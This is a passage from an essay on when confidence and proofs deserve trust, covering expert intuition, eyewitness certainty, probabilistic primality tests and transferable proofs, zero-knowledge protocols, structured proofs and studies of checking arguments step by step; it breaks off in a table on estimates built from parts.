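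### The illusion of explanatory depth

People can also be too sure that they understand how something works. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, began with 16 graduate students, who rated their understanding of 48 things on a seven-point scale. The students then wrote the fullest step-by-step explanation they could of how a few of these things worked, such as a zip, a flush toilet or a cylinder lock, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell. They had been told nothing new, but had found while writing that they didn't know the steps. Rozenblit and Keil called this an "illusion of explanatory depth". In later experiments, it was much weaker for facts, for procedures such as recipes, and for the plots of films.

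One likely reason is that people rarely have to explain a lock. Someone who can't name a capital city notices at once, but someone who can use a lock and picture its parts may never discover that they don't know what the pins do. A reader can easily apply this to a technical claim by asking the speaker to write out the mechanism before saying how sure they are. If their confidence drops, the new figure is probably more reliable than the old one. The written steps still need checking even if their confidence stays the same.

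### When confidence deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's confidence is an unreliable guide to whether an intuition is right. They recommended looking at where the expert learned. Intuition can be trustworthy if the environment contains regular cues to what will happen next and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fires and chess positions offer such cues, but the long-run prices of individual shares mostly do not, so decades of experience with them may not produce skill.

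Kahneman had encountered this problem as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. He and his colleagues watched candidates for officer training do a group exercise and felt they could see who would make a leader. Follow-up reports showed that their forecasts were hardly better than guesses, yet they felt just as sure about the next candidates. He and Klein add that an expert may have real skill in some parts of a job and none in others, without noticing where the skill ends. For example, an engineer soon learns whether her designs pass a load test, but may retire before anyone learns whether they last a century.

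Studies of eyewitnesses provide the strongest evidence that confidence can be a good guide to accuracy. In *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, Wixted and Wells (2017) argued that a witness's confidence does indicate accuracy in a first identification made under good conditions. After many wrongful convictions, psychologists had often told courts that the two had little to do with each other. Under good conditions, the line-up contains only one suspect, who doesn't stand out, and the officer running it doesn't know who the suspect is, warns the witness that the culprit may be absent, and records the witness's confidence immediately. In laboratory studies that met these conditions, witnesses who picked the suspect with high confidence were right about 97 per cent of the time.

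That figure assumes that the suspect is guilty in half of the line-ups, and it corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 32. If the suspect were innocent in four line-ups out of five, the same ratio would give only about 89 per cent. It also matters when a witness's certainty is measured. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett examined 161 trials of people whom witnesses had wrongly identified and DNA tests later cleared. The witnesses were generally certain in court, but in 57 per cent of the cases the trial record shows that they had been unsure at first. Something had since made them more confident without making them more accurate, perhaps an officer's approving remark or simple repetition. A listener should therefore ask how sure a witness was before anyone else reacted, and should ask the same about a scientist who has been defending a claim for years.

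### Belief in unproved statements

Mathematicians are often very confident about statements that nobody has proved. The mathematician Timothy Gowers defends this confidence in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023). One of his examples is Goldbach's conjecture, that any even number from 6 upwards can be made by adding two odd primes, as 1,979 and 5 make 1,984. Computers have confirmed it for every even number up to 4 × 10^18.

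Some patterns in number theory continue for a long time and then fail, so the long run of successes is not the best evidence. The number e^(π√163) is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, and anyone who calculated only the first twelve decimal places would reasonably have taken it for a whole number. Gowers gives more weight to the number of ways in which each even number splits into two primes. Apart from constraints such as not being divisible by small numbers, primes behave much as if they were picked at random. A random model built on this idea predicts roughly how many ways each even number can be split, and that even multiples of 3 should have about twice as many on average as other even numbers. The actual counts closely match these predictions. If the model keeps working, a large even number with no such pair would be an extraordinary exception.

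Following George Pólya, another mathematician who wrote about plausible reasoning, Gowers uses Bayes's formula to show why a precise prediction counts for so much. Suppose a hypothesis A implies a result B, and B turns out to be true. Then

P(A given B) = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B given not-A) × P(not-A)]

Suppose hypothesis A starts at 50 per cent. If B had a 2 per cent chance of being true without A, learning B raises A to 98 per cent. If B had a 90 per cent chance anyway, A rises only to about 53 per cent. This is the likelihood ratio again, and it explains why one more even number that splits into two primes adds so little, since mathematicians already know that primes are plentiful enough to make such a pair likely. These figures are illustrative, and Gowers himself thinks that mathematicians work with vaguer judgements such as "extremely likely".

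The meaning of "probably true" is less obvious for a statement that is either true or false for all time. Gowers suggests that mathematicians are judging whether there is likely to be a reason for an exception. His "no-miracle principle" holds that if an apparent miracle happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. In centuries of work, mathematicians have found no hint of a reason why some enormous even number should not be the sum of two primes. The argument can mislead, as it would have for e^(π√163), where the reason lies in advanced number theory and few people would think of it.

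Gowers is less sure of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about a function closely tied to the distribution of the primes. Speaking as a non-expert, he puts its probability at 90 per cent or more. Andrew Odlyzko has computed huge numbers of the function's zeros, the points at which it equals zero, without finding a counterexample, but he wouldn't be especially surprised if a large one existed. He has noticed that the function settles into its long-run behaviour very slowly, so even his calculations may not be representative. Someone who knows this reason, and not only that the two men differ, can ask how slowly the function settles and whether that weakens the evidence.

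Proof doesn't entirely remove the need for such judgements. Scientific American's *Proofs and Guarantees* points out that every proof starts from axioms it does not prove. Mathematicians accept these because they seem self-evident or because they have the right consequences. In the first case, the derivation rests on a feeling of certainty. But a feeling that nearly everyone shares about very simple statements has a much better record than one person's feeling about a hard one.

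### When two experts are equally sure

Suppose two experts contradict each other and both are certain. If each one's certainty has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the first multiplies the odds of the claim by 1.5, the second divides them by 1.5, and the listener is back at the original odds. The same happens if both ratios are 20. But experts that reliable should rarely contradict each other when certain, so the listener might first ask whether they are talking about the same claim.

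When two experts are equally certain but disagree, their track records can show whose certainty is better evidence. Suppose both are sure of 90 per cent of the true claims they consider, but the first is sure of only 30 per cent of the false ones and the second of 60 per cent. Dividing each expert's rate for true claims by their rate for false ones gives ratios of 3 and 1.5. Their disagreement then doubles the odds in favour of the first expert's view, which raises an even chance to 67 per cent. The first expert has this advantage because they are sure of fewer false claims. Someone who is certain about everything has a ratio of 1 however often they are right, so their certainty doesn't help anyone pick out their mistakes.

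A short track record can easily mislead. An expert who is right 70 per cent of the time will still get at least nine out of ten right about 15 per cent of the time by luck. The record also has to include the confident claims that failed, which people tend not to list, and something other than the experts' own opinions must have settled who was right. It should also cover the same sort of question. A mathematician whose twenty short papers have all held up has no record yet on 500-page proofs, and confident specialists have ended up on opposite sides of disputes over long proofs.

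## Why can a derivation convince someone who does not trust its author?

A derivation can convince even a reader who thinks its author dishonest, whereas a track record helps only a listener who knows it. The philosopher Don Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, argued that mathematicians accept some proofs that are less reliable than evidence they reject. His main example is a test for prime numbers. His argument suggests that derivations do not convince distrustful readers by being more certain than any other evidence.

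### The Miller–Rabin test

The simplest way to prove that a number n is prime is trial division, dividing n by every whole number from 2 up to its square root and finding that none goes in exactly. This would take far too long for a number with hundreds of digits. The Miller–Rabin test is much faster. It looks for a "witness", a smaller number with a property it could not have if n were prime.

To test an odd number n, halve n − 1 repeatedly until the result, d, is odd. Pick a random number b from 1 to n − 1 and find the remainder when b^d is divided by n. If this is 1 or n − 1, b is not a witness. Otherwise, keep squaring the remainder and dividing by n to get a new remainder, stopping just before the exponent of b reaches n − 1. If any of these remainders is n − 1, b is not a witness. If none is, b is a witness and n is composite.

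The rule depends on two facts about primes. If n is prime, b^(n−1) leaves remainder 1, and the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and n − 1. The squarings must therefore end at 1 and can reach it only by starting at 1 or passing through n − 1, so a prime has no witnesses.

For 2,047, which is 23 × 89, halving 2,046 once gives the odd number 1,023, so there is nothing left to square. Dividing 3^1,023 by 2,047 leaves remainder 1,565, so 3 is a witness and proves that 2,047 is composite without revealing the factors. Someone who picked 2 would not learn whether 2,047 is prime, because 2^11 is 2,048, which leaves remainder 1, and 2^1,023 is (2^11)^93, so it also leaves remainder 1.

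Rabin proved that at least three-quarters of the numbers below any odd composite n are witnesses. If someone picks k of these numbers independently at random, the chance that none of them is a witness is at most 1/4^k. For k = 20, this bound is about 1 in 1.1 trillion.

That is the chance that a composite number passes, not the chance that a number that has passed is composite. Only about one in 690 numbers with 300 digits is prime, so before any testing the odds are about 689 to 1 against a random number of that size being prime. After twenty rounds without a witness, the chance that it is composite is at most about one in 1.6 billion, and ten more rounds would make that limit about a million times smaller.

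### Fallis's challenge

Mathematicians are willing to use numbers that have passed a probabilistic primality test for encryption, but they won't say the test has established that a number is prime. Passing it isn't enough to put a number on the list of largest known primes. Fallis looked for a reason for this refusal that had to do with finding out the truth, and found none that satisfied him.

Mathematicians count trial division as proof that a number is prime, but not the Miller–Rabin test. Reliability doesn't explain the difference, because trial division on a large number takes so many calculations that someone is more likely to make a slip in it than to be misled by Miller–Rabin. Ease of correction doesn't explain it, because mathematicians once took eleven years to find the error in a famous argument, whereas someone who doubts a Miller–Rabin result can repeat the test with more numbers.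 Understanding doesn't explain it either, since trial division gives hardly any.

Fallis concedes that a deductive proof cannot mislead anyone who carries it out correctly, while the Miller–Rabin test can mislead through bad luck. He doesn't see why this difference should matter so much, given that people make mistakes and the total risk of error can be lower with the test. Published proofs also leave out steps, and some depend on computer calculations that no reader could do by hand. In *more on probabilistic proofs*, a post to a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, Fallis was inclined to say that statements confirmed by such a test ought to appear in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

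One answer is that the test gives high probability without giving knowledge. Hamami, in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, compares the test to drawing balls from an urn in which either every ball is white or more than three-quarters are black. After twenty white balls, all are almost certainly white. Most philosophers would still hesitate to say that we know the next ball won't be black, just as they deny that the holder of a lottery ticket knows it will lose. They may be right about the word "know", but that doesn't make the test less reliable, and someone deciding only how far to believe a claim could reasonably ignore the distinction.

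### Proofs that transfer

In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, Easwaran (2009) accepted nearly all of Fallis's points and proposed a different criterion. A proof is transferable if its steps alone would convince a relevant expert. The expert may need to know the field and fill in routine gaps, but doesn't need to know who wrote the proof or how the author found it. A Miller–Rabin result is not transferable, because the reader must also believe that the author picked the numbers at random.

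For example, a dishonest author could "prove" that 2,047 is prime by listing the powers of 2 from 2 to 1,024, together with the ten numbers left by subtracting each of these from 2,047. None of the twenty is a witness, and a reader who checked every calculation would find it correct. If the author had picked the numbers at random, this would be evidence of a trillion to one. Since she picked them because they pass, it is no evidence, but the reader cannot tell from the printed page how she picked them.

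Taking the test numbers from a fixed public list, such as successive digits of π, would stop authors from choosing them to suit n, but authors could still pick an n that passes with that list. Easwaran imagines an argument that needs only one prime from some large set. The author could search the set for a composite number that happens to pass and not mention the search.

An author who did pick at random knows that she did, so her own evidence is as good as Fallis says. Easwaran therefore calls transferability a social virtue, because it benefits a community but not a mathematician working alone. If every published proof is transferable, nobody needs special authority, and later readers can recheck old arguments when standards of rigour rise. Mathematicians still take a great deal on trust, especially from outside their own specialities, but with transferable proofs no particular result has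 to depend on that trust.

### Running the test again

Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replied that a reader doesn't have to trust the author's random numbers, because anyone can repeat the test with their own. He imagines a paper stating that 2^6,972,593 − 1 is prime, "as the reader can verify" by running Miller–Rabin for as many rounds as they find convincing. The numbers the author used are only part of the history of the result, like a remark that she first proved a lemma in another way.

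Easwaran anticipated this and answered that a reader who picks new numbers goes through different steps, so the author's proof is not what convinced them. Jackson thinks this demands too much, since readers of ordinary proofs also take different steps from the author's. A paper might state without comment that 3/10 is less than 4/13. Some readers will cross-multiply and others will compare decimals, but nobody would say that the proof has failed to transfer.

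Jackson seems to be right about trusting the author. A reader who reruns the test relies on their own source of random numbers, not on anyone's honesty about the original run. The best they can offer the next reader is an invitation to run it again. Scientists are in the same position with experiments, which others can repeat but cannot verify from the published report alone. Easwaran agrees that probabilistic proofs are reproducible in this sense, and he leaves open whether mathematicians should settle for that. Fallis later granted that a community's goals help explain how mathematicians choose their methods, but he still denied that the goals served by transferability explain a complete ban on probabilistic proofs.

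The objection is weaker when a computation is hard to repeat. Rerunning Miller–Rabin on a number with a few hundred digits takes almost no time, but few readers could repeat a computation that took a month on a large computer.

### The built-in opponent

In *Deductive proofs*, the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes (2012) gives a historical explanation of why a proof can convince someone who does not trust its author. In her view, deductive argument began in ancient Greece as a kind of debate. A proponent tried to establish a conclusion from premises the opponent had granted, and the opponent tried to find a counterexample to some step. When such arguments moved from speech to writing, the opponent's role became a requirement of the method. An author has to write each step so that no opponent could object to it, even if no opponent ever reads it.

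The reader of a derivation is like an opponent in a debate, who has no reason to trust the other side. The author may therefore use only premises that the reader already accepts, and can't offer their own word as support. This also suggests why a list of supposedly random numbers doesn't belong in a proof, since an opponent would ask how the author had chosen them.

Authors overlook their own mistakes, so real opponents are still necessary. In 2011 the mathematician Edward Nelson announced a proof that the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict one another. Others examined it at once, Terence Tao found a flaw, and Nelson withdrew the claim. They could find the error quickly because Nelson had given them steps to check, whereas they could not have found it if they had only his reputation to go on.

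Dutilh Novaes's account describes an ideal, and one reader of her article pointed out that working mathematicians often use results they have never tried to attack. A careful author can state this dependence by writing "if the earlier theorem holds, then mine holds". That conditional can be transferable even when the earlier theorem isn't.

### Accepted proofs with mistakes in them

Mathematicians knowingly accept some proofs with serious mistakes, though such proofs should not count if experts must be able to convince themselves from the steps alone. In *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, Habgood-Coote and Tanswell examine the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of certain algebraic structures. Dozens of mathematicians wrote its proof, which runs to around 10,000 pages, and no single person has followed all of it. The proof has known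 errors and probably others that nobody has found. Specialists still call the classification a theorem, largely because they expect to be able to repair whatever is wrong.

Habgood-Coote and Tanswell suggest that such a proof may be transferable to a community even if it isn't transferable to any one member, since specialists have together approved all its parts. D'Alessandro, in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, thinks this deals with the proof's length but not its errors. A group can divide up a text that is too long for one person, but if a step is wrong, somebody still has to notice it and supply mathematics that isn't on the page.

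D'Alessandro concludes that mathematicians apply a weaker standard, which he calls corrigibility. A proof is corrigible if it is correct in outline and experts could repair its faults with methods they already have. To show why repairability alone is not enough, he imagines a student who half remembers a textbook proof and writes a few muddled lines. Any teacher could turn them into a correct proof, but no journal would print them, because the student has no workable plan.

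Referees' habits support his description. D'Alessandro cites Line Andersen, who interviewed seven mathematicians and found that referees usually ask whether each part of a proof seems plausible, given what they know, and check line by line only the parts that surprise them. The sample is small, but a survey of journal editors found something similar. About half said that referees should check some of a paper's arguments in detail but not necessarily all.

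The Miller–Rabin test still does not count as an acceptable proof. D'Alessandro splits transferability into two properties. A proof is evaluable if a competent reader could in principle check each step, and impeccable if it already contains everything a typical expert needs to see that it is correct. He thinks acceptable proofs must be evaluable but need not be impeccable. A faulty proof can be evaluable because readers can inspect the faulty step, but the Miller–Rabin test is not evaluable because no reader can inspect the author's random choice of numbers.

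The weaker standard has a drawback for a distrustful reader. Someone who accepts a proof as corrigible no longer relies on the author, but does rely on other experts to find and fix its faults. D'Alessandro argues that this tradeoff is good for mathematics as a whole. In 2020, the median time for leading journals to accept a paper was already more than a year and a half, and stricter checking would lengthen it. People repeatedly scrutinize important theorems as they use them, and an error in a neglected paper does little damage. This argument is less reassuring to an engineer whose design depends on a neglected paper.

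### When the author still matters

Probability theory gives a more general reason for ignoring an author's standing once the argument is on the table. Suppose a fire produces smoke and the smoke sets off an alarm. Someone in another room who hears the alarm has good evidence of a fire. Someone who can already see the smoke learns nothing further from the alarm, because the alarm responds only to the smoke. In symbols,

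P(fire given smoke and alarm) = P(fire given smoke)

If a fire sets off an alarm only through its smoke, someone who already knows there is smoke learns nothing more about the fire from the alarm. Statisticians say that the smoke "screens off" the alarm from the fire. Arguments can screen off expert opinion from the truth in the same way. True claims tend to have good arguments for them, and experts come to believe the claims because of those arguments. An expert's belief is then evidence that a good argument exists, and a reader who has the argument no longer needs that evidence. If a professor and a schoolchild both say that 2^67 − 1 is composite, the professor deserves more belief, but they deserve equal belief once each has written out the factors Cole found.

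The screening is complete only if the reader can judge the whole argument. Suppose, using invented figures, that a careful author's derivations are sound 95 per cent of the time and a careless author's 60 per cent. A reader checks one derivation by each, never rejects a sound one, and finds no fault in either. The table shows the chance that each derivation is sound, depending on how good the reader is at catching faults.

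| Share of faulty derivations the reader would catch | Careful author | Careless author |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| 20% | 96% | 65% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 94% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

A reader who would catch only a fifth of the faults in a derivation should still care a great deal about who wrote it. A layperson who accepts a page of unfamiliar algebra without following it is probably close to the first row, however convincing the page seems. A reader may also catch a smaller share of the faults when the author intends to deceive, because such an author can put a fault where it is hardest to see.

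Who the author is matters more when the argument isn't deductive. If a conclusion follows deductively from its premises, it follows whatever else is true. But in an argument from evidence, results that the author leaves out can change the conclusion, as with the researcher who tested twenty supplements and reported one. A well-informed author is more likely to know about such results, and an honest one is more likely to mention them. An author's experience also matters when they can't write the whole argument down, as with the builder and his feel for old walls.

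### Certificates

Ideally, then, an author would supply a certificate, which is extra output that makes an answer easy to verify, such as Cole's two factors. Even a busy reader can check it completely, and the check doesn't depend on how the author found it.

Checking an answer can take far less work than finding one, because a search has to deal with the candidates that fail. Suppose someone asks whether a traveller can visit twenty towns, each exactly once, using only the existing roads between them. The towns can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways. Clever methods avoid trying them all, but anyone given a successful route can confirm it by checking that its nineteen roads exist. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that some problems with quickly checkable answers cannot be solved quickly. Whether this is true is the P versus NP question.

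Often only one of the two possible answers has an obvious certificate. Easwaran describes a method, also from Fallis's work, that uses DNA strands to search for a route of this kind. If a route exists, a strand that survives the process will almost certainly encode it, and a reader can check that route against the map. If no strand survives, there is very probably no route, but the reader has to trust the experimenter's report of what was in the test tube.

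A Miller–Rabin witness is a certificate that a number is composite. Primes also have certificates, though less obvious ones. Fallis notes that Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short proof of its primality. For 107, the certificate contains the number 2 and the factorisation 106 = 2 × 53. The reader checks that 2^106 leaves remainder 1 on division by 107, while 2^53 leaves 106 and 2^2 leaves 4. So no power of 2 before the 106th leaves 1. The first 106 powers therefore leave 106 different remainders, which must be all the numbers from 1 to 106. None of these remainders can share a factor with 107, so 107 is prime. A full certificate also includes a smaller one of the same kind for 53.

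This proof is transferable, and nobody needs to trust the author's random numbers. But to produce it, the author has to factorise n − 1, which can be very hard when n is large. Pratt had shown that a short proof always exists, but not that anyone could always find one quickly. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal and two colleagues found a different deductive test that is always reasonably fast. Fallis can still ask what was wrong, in principle, with the probabilistic evidence.

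Many claims have no certificate. An engineer, for example, cannot give a reader anything that would let them confirm in an afternoon that a bridge will stand for a century. A certificate also supports only the claim it certifies, and readers can easily assume it supports more.

### Conviction that cannot be passed on

In the 1980s the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff showed that someone can prove that a claim is true without revealing anything else. They called this a zero-knowledge proof. A small example is the claim that some whole number has a square that leaves remainder 23 on division by 77. The number 10 is a certificate, since 100 is 77 + 23. The prover wants to convince a verifier without revealing the 10. (With 77 anyone could find it by trial. In practice, the prover would use the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long,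 and finding the root would be as hard as finding the primes.)

The prover picks a secret random number, say 6, and announces the remainder its square leaves, 36. The verifier tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the prover reveals the 6, and the verifier checks that 6² leaves 36. If it lands tails, the prover reveals 6 × 10, or 60, and the verifier checks that 60² and 36 × 23 leave the same remainder, 58. They repeat the exchange with a new secret number.

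If no square left remainder 23, the prover could prepare a correct answer to heads or to tails but not both, because dividing the tails answer by the heads answer (in arithmetic with remainders) would give a root of 23. This assumes the verifier refuses any announcement that shares a factor with 77. So a false claim passes each toss at most half the time, and passes all of twenty tosses at most about once in a million.

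The verifier still learns nothing about the 10. After heads she sees a random number and its square, and after tails she sees 60, which could have come from any root because the 6 stays secret. She could have written a similar record herself by deciding in advance that the coin would land tails, choosing 4 as the answer, and working backwards to an announcement of 71. The check succeeds because 4² is 16 and 71 × 23 also leaves a remainder of 16.

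For the same reason, she can't use the record to convince anyone else. She is convinced because she tossed the coin after hearing the announcement, and a third person has only her word for that. A list of Miller–Rabin numbers has the same weakness, but in this protocol it is intentional, so that the prover can satisfy one verifier without giving her anything that would persuade others.

Later versions replace the coin with a public function that computes the tosses from the prover's announcements. Anyone can then check the record and be convinced, while the 10 stays secret. The reader now has to assume that the prover could not control which tosses the function produces. As with the digits of π, the prover can also try different announcements in private until a false claim happens to pass. With twenty tosses, that would take about a million attempts, which a computer can make in seconds,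 so practical systems make a lucky pass far less likely.

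## Does breaking an argument into small steps make it more reliable?

A reader can check Cole's factors with a single multiplication, but most derivations have many steps, and one wrong step can leave the conclusion without support. If a derivation has twenty necessary steps, and its author has an independent 2 per cent chance of getting each one wrong, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent.

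If a checker catches 90 per cent of the wrong steps and the author repairs them, the chance of an error in each step falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and the chance that all twenty are right rises to about 96 per cent. But the checker may share some of the author's blind spots, perhaps because both learned the subject from the same book. If the checker can't see 30 per cent of the errors and catches 90 per cent of the rest, 37 per cent of the errors survive, and the chance that all twenty steps are right is only about 86 per cent.

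| Who checks | Errors that survive | Chance that all twenty steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 67% |
| One checker with no blind spot | 10% | 96% |
| One checker with the author's blind spot | 37% | 86% |
| Two checkers with the author's blind spot | 31% | 88% |
| One checker with the blind spot and one without | 4% | 98.5% |

A second checker with the same blind spot adds very little, and no number of them could raise the chance above 89 per cent.

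### When smaller steps help

These numbers are invented, and several of the assumptions behind them fail in practice. Errors tend to come in groups, because an author who misunderstands a definition will misuse it in every step that depends on it. This makes 67 per cent too pessimistic. If every derivation were either wrong throughout or right throughout, 98 per cent would have no errors. The assumption that checkers make their mistakes independently of authors makes the results too optimistic. Two further assumptions are that repairs never introduce new errors and that a checker examines step nineteen as carefully as step one.

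The 67 per cent is the chance that no step is wrong. The conclusion can still be true if a step is wrong, and experts may be able to repair that step easily, as with the published proofs that D'Alessandro calls corrigible.

Splitting an argument into smaller steps can make it more reliable if it makes errors easier to catch, but splitting alone doesn't reduce the risk. If each of twenty steps has a 2 per cent chance of error, and the author divides each into two steps with half the risk, the chance that every step is correct stays at 67 per cent. If a checker then catches 60 per cent of the errors in large steps but 90 per cent in small ones, that chance rises to about 85 per cent for the twenty large steps and about 96 per cent for the forty small ones. Even if the author needs sixty small steps, which lowers the chance to 55 per cent before checking, checking raises it to 94 per cent, still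 higher than for the large steps.

### Lamport's structured proofs

In *How to Write a Proof* (1993), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport describes a way of writing proofs that he devised, meant to make them more reliable. He needed to prove the correctness of algorithms in which several processes run at once. He recalls that he began with the usual mixture of prose and formulas, but got lost in the details and couldn't keep track of what he had proved. Programmers deal with complexity by dividing a program into parts and those parts into smaller parts, so he tried the same with proofs.

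A structured proof begins with a short list of numbered steps. Each step has its own proof, which is either a brief justification naming the facts it uses or another list of smaller steps. The last step in each list draws the conclusion from the steps before it. Here is a simplified example, which sets out the earlier argument that 2^n − 1 is composite whenever n is composite:

- **1.** n = ab, where a and b are whole numbers greater than 1. (Definition of "composite".)
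- **2.** 2^a − 1 divides 2^n − 1.
  - **2.1.** 2^n = (2^a)^b. (Step 1.)
  - **2.2.** If x is a whole number greater than 1, x − 1 divides x^b − 1. (The other factor is x^(b−1) + … + x + 1.)
  - **2.3.** Therefore 2^a − 1 divides 2^n − 1. (Steps 2.1 and 2.2, with x = 2^a.)
- **3.** 2^a − 1 is greater than 1 and less than 2^n − 1. (By step 1, a is greater than 1 and less than n.)
- **4.** Therefore 2^n − 1 is composite. (Steps 2 and 3.)

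A quick prose version can easily leave out step 3. Without it, someone could write 7 as 1 × 7, observe that 2^1 − 1 divides 2^7 − 1, and wrongly conclude that the prime 127 is composite, even though 2^1 − 1 is just 1. Colyer (2015), in *How to write a 21st Century Proof*, quotes Lamport's remark that omitting such a hypothesis, for example that a set must not be empty, may be trivial in a theorem but a serious bug in an algorithm.

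Lamport writes that most mathematicians, when they first see such a proof, say they don't want to read all those details. He answers that this is why they should want the hierarchy, since a reader who already believes a step can skip everything beneath it. An earlier method of structuring proofs, by Leron, aimed at better communication, but it seemed to Lamport no better than ordinary prose at preventing errors. On his view, then, the detail prevents errors, and readers can tolerate so much of it because of the hierarchy.

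Lamport presents the method as a compromise in *Computer-Hindered Verification (Humans Can Do It Too)*. He argues that ordinary proofs are so easy to write that people readily "prove" false theorems, while mechanical checkers almost rule out false theorems but make true ones very hard to prove. The Aperiodical's *Leslie Lamport thinks your proofs are bad* (2017) covers a talk in which he called the usual style of proof too terse and too dependent on prose, and adds that the mathematician Michael Atiyah was less sure. Lamport's *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (2011) draws on his twenty years of writing such proofs, but that experience doesn't show how many errors the method removes, and people willing to write this way may be unusually careful to begin with.

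### An audit of human-written steps

Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, measured how often the steps people write follow from the premises they cite. They used P-FOLIO, a collection of logic problems for which human annotators wrote derivations and named the premises or earlier steps behind each step. An AI model translated the steps into formal logic, and a program called Z3 tested whether each followed from its cited support. If a step failed, Z3 tested it again using all the problem's original premises. Ansari and Liza then examined the remaining failures by hand.

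The 386 derivations contained 1,514 steps, or nearly four each.

| Result | Steps |
|---|---|
| Followed from the cited support | 1,075 |
| Followed only from the full set of premises | 191 |
| Human reasoning error | 21 |
| Error in translating the step into logic | 11 |
| Error in the dataset's own logical version of the problem | 7 |
| Not tested | 209 |

Of the 1,305 tested steps, 230 did not follow from what the annotator cited, but 191 of those did follow from the premises as a whole. In one problem, the first premise is that Heinrich Schmidt was a German politician, and the second is that he was a member of two parliaments. The annotator concluded that some German politician was a member of both, but cited only the second premise. A reader can quickly find the missing premise here, but finding a missing result could take much longer in a derivation with hundreds of earlier results.

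The 21 reasoning errors are more serious. In one, the premise is that the song "As It Was" is not both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The annotator concluded that it is neither, but the premise only implies that at least one of the two is false. The annotator may have missed this because a Harry Styles song is obviously not from the 12th century.

Reasoning errors make up 1.6 per cent of the tested steps, close to the 2 per cent in the model, but the match is partly a coincidence. These were short puzzles, and the audit left out more than half of the available derivations, mostly because the dataset's logical version of the problem did not support its own answer. Some steps may also have passed because of a bad translation. Ansari and Liza judged the translation faithful in 46 of the 50 passed steps they inspected. Some of the 21 errors came from relying on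 an earlier step that was wrong, so the errors were not independent.

Only 202 of the 386 derivations met every criterion. In 11 of the others, no tested step failed, but the derivation did not prove the intended claim. A checker therefore has to confirm that the last step is the original claim, in addition to checking each step.

### Missing premises and shifting words

A reader can supply a missing premise without noticing. Scientific American's *Computer Scientist Tells Mathematicians How To Write Proofs* sets out some algebra in lines to show how much easier it is to follow than the same reasoning in words:

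(x + 5)² = 64
x + 5 = 8
x = 3
x² = 9

The second line follows only if x + 5 is positive. If negative numbers are allowed, x could also be −13, and x² would be 169. Anyone used to problems about lengths will automatically assume that x + 5 is positive, and a checker with the same habit will approve the step. This is one way an author and a checker can overlook the same unstated premise.

A word that changes meaning between steps can cause the same trouble. Suppose someone writes in one step that 1 is prime, because its only divisor is itself, and in another that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from their order. Each statement is true on some definition of "prime". But if 1 counts as prime, 6 is both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3, so the second statement is false. Two checkers who each see only one of these steps could both approve, each using the definition that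 makes their step true.

The research organisation Ought (2020) ran an experiment on judging arguments step by step, hoping that people might eventually evaluate very long arguments by dividing them among many judges. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and built an argument for the claim from smaller claims and quotations. A second expert picked quotations to rebut it. Judges who had not read the review then rated individual steps without seeing the others, and the method accepted the claim only if every step passed.

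Ought analysed 49 such arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When they judged the steps of the fullest arguments, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and only 1 of the false ones, an accuracy of 69 per cent. But Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the results, and another plausible setting gave an accuracy of 59 per cent. Single-step arguments reached 65 per cent, and the experiment could not establish that the longer ones did better. Judges also disagreed widely about the same steps.

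Under one setting, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world although China had banned it. The steps established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the political statement was the reason for the excitement. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The rebutter could only quote from the review, so it could not directly point out that evidence was missing.

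Another false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", but meant immature adults. Clues to their age were scattered through the review, including one character's college degree. A judge could have resolved the ambiguity by reading the whole review, but not from a few short quotations.

The method also rejected true claims, often because the evidence was indirect. A reviewer may make it clear over two paragraphs that a film is good without writing any one sentence that proves it, so dividing the passage into quotations can lose the evidence.

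### Estimates built from parts

A step in a derivation either follows or doesn't, but in forecasting and planning, people often break a question into parts that they can only estimate, and the errors multiply. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities, such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year. Some guessed the number directly, while others estimated its parts and multiplied them. The table gives the typical error for some of these quantities as a factor, so 2 means twice or half the true value.

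| Quantity | Guessed outright | Built from parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents in a year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 4.9 | 47 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

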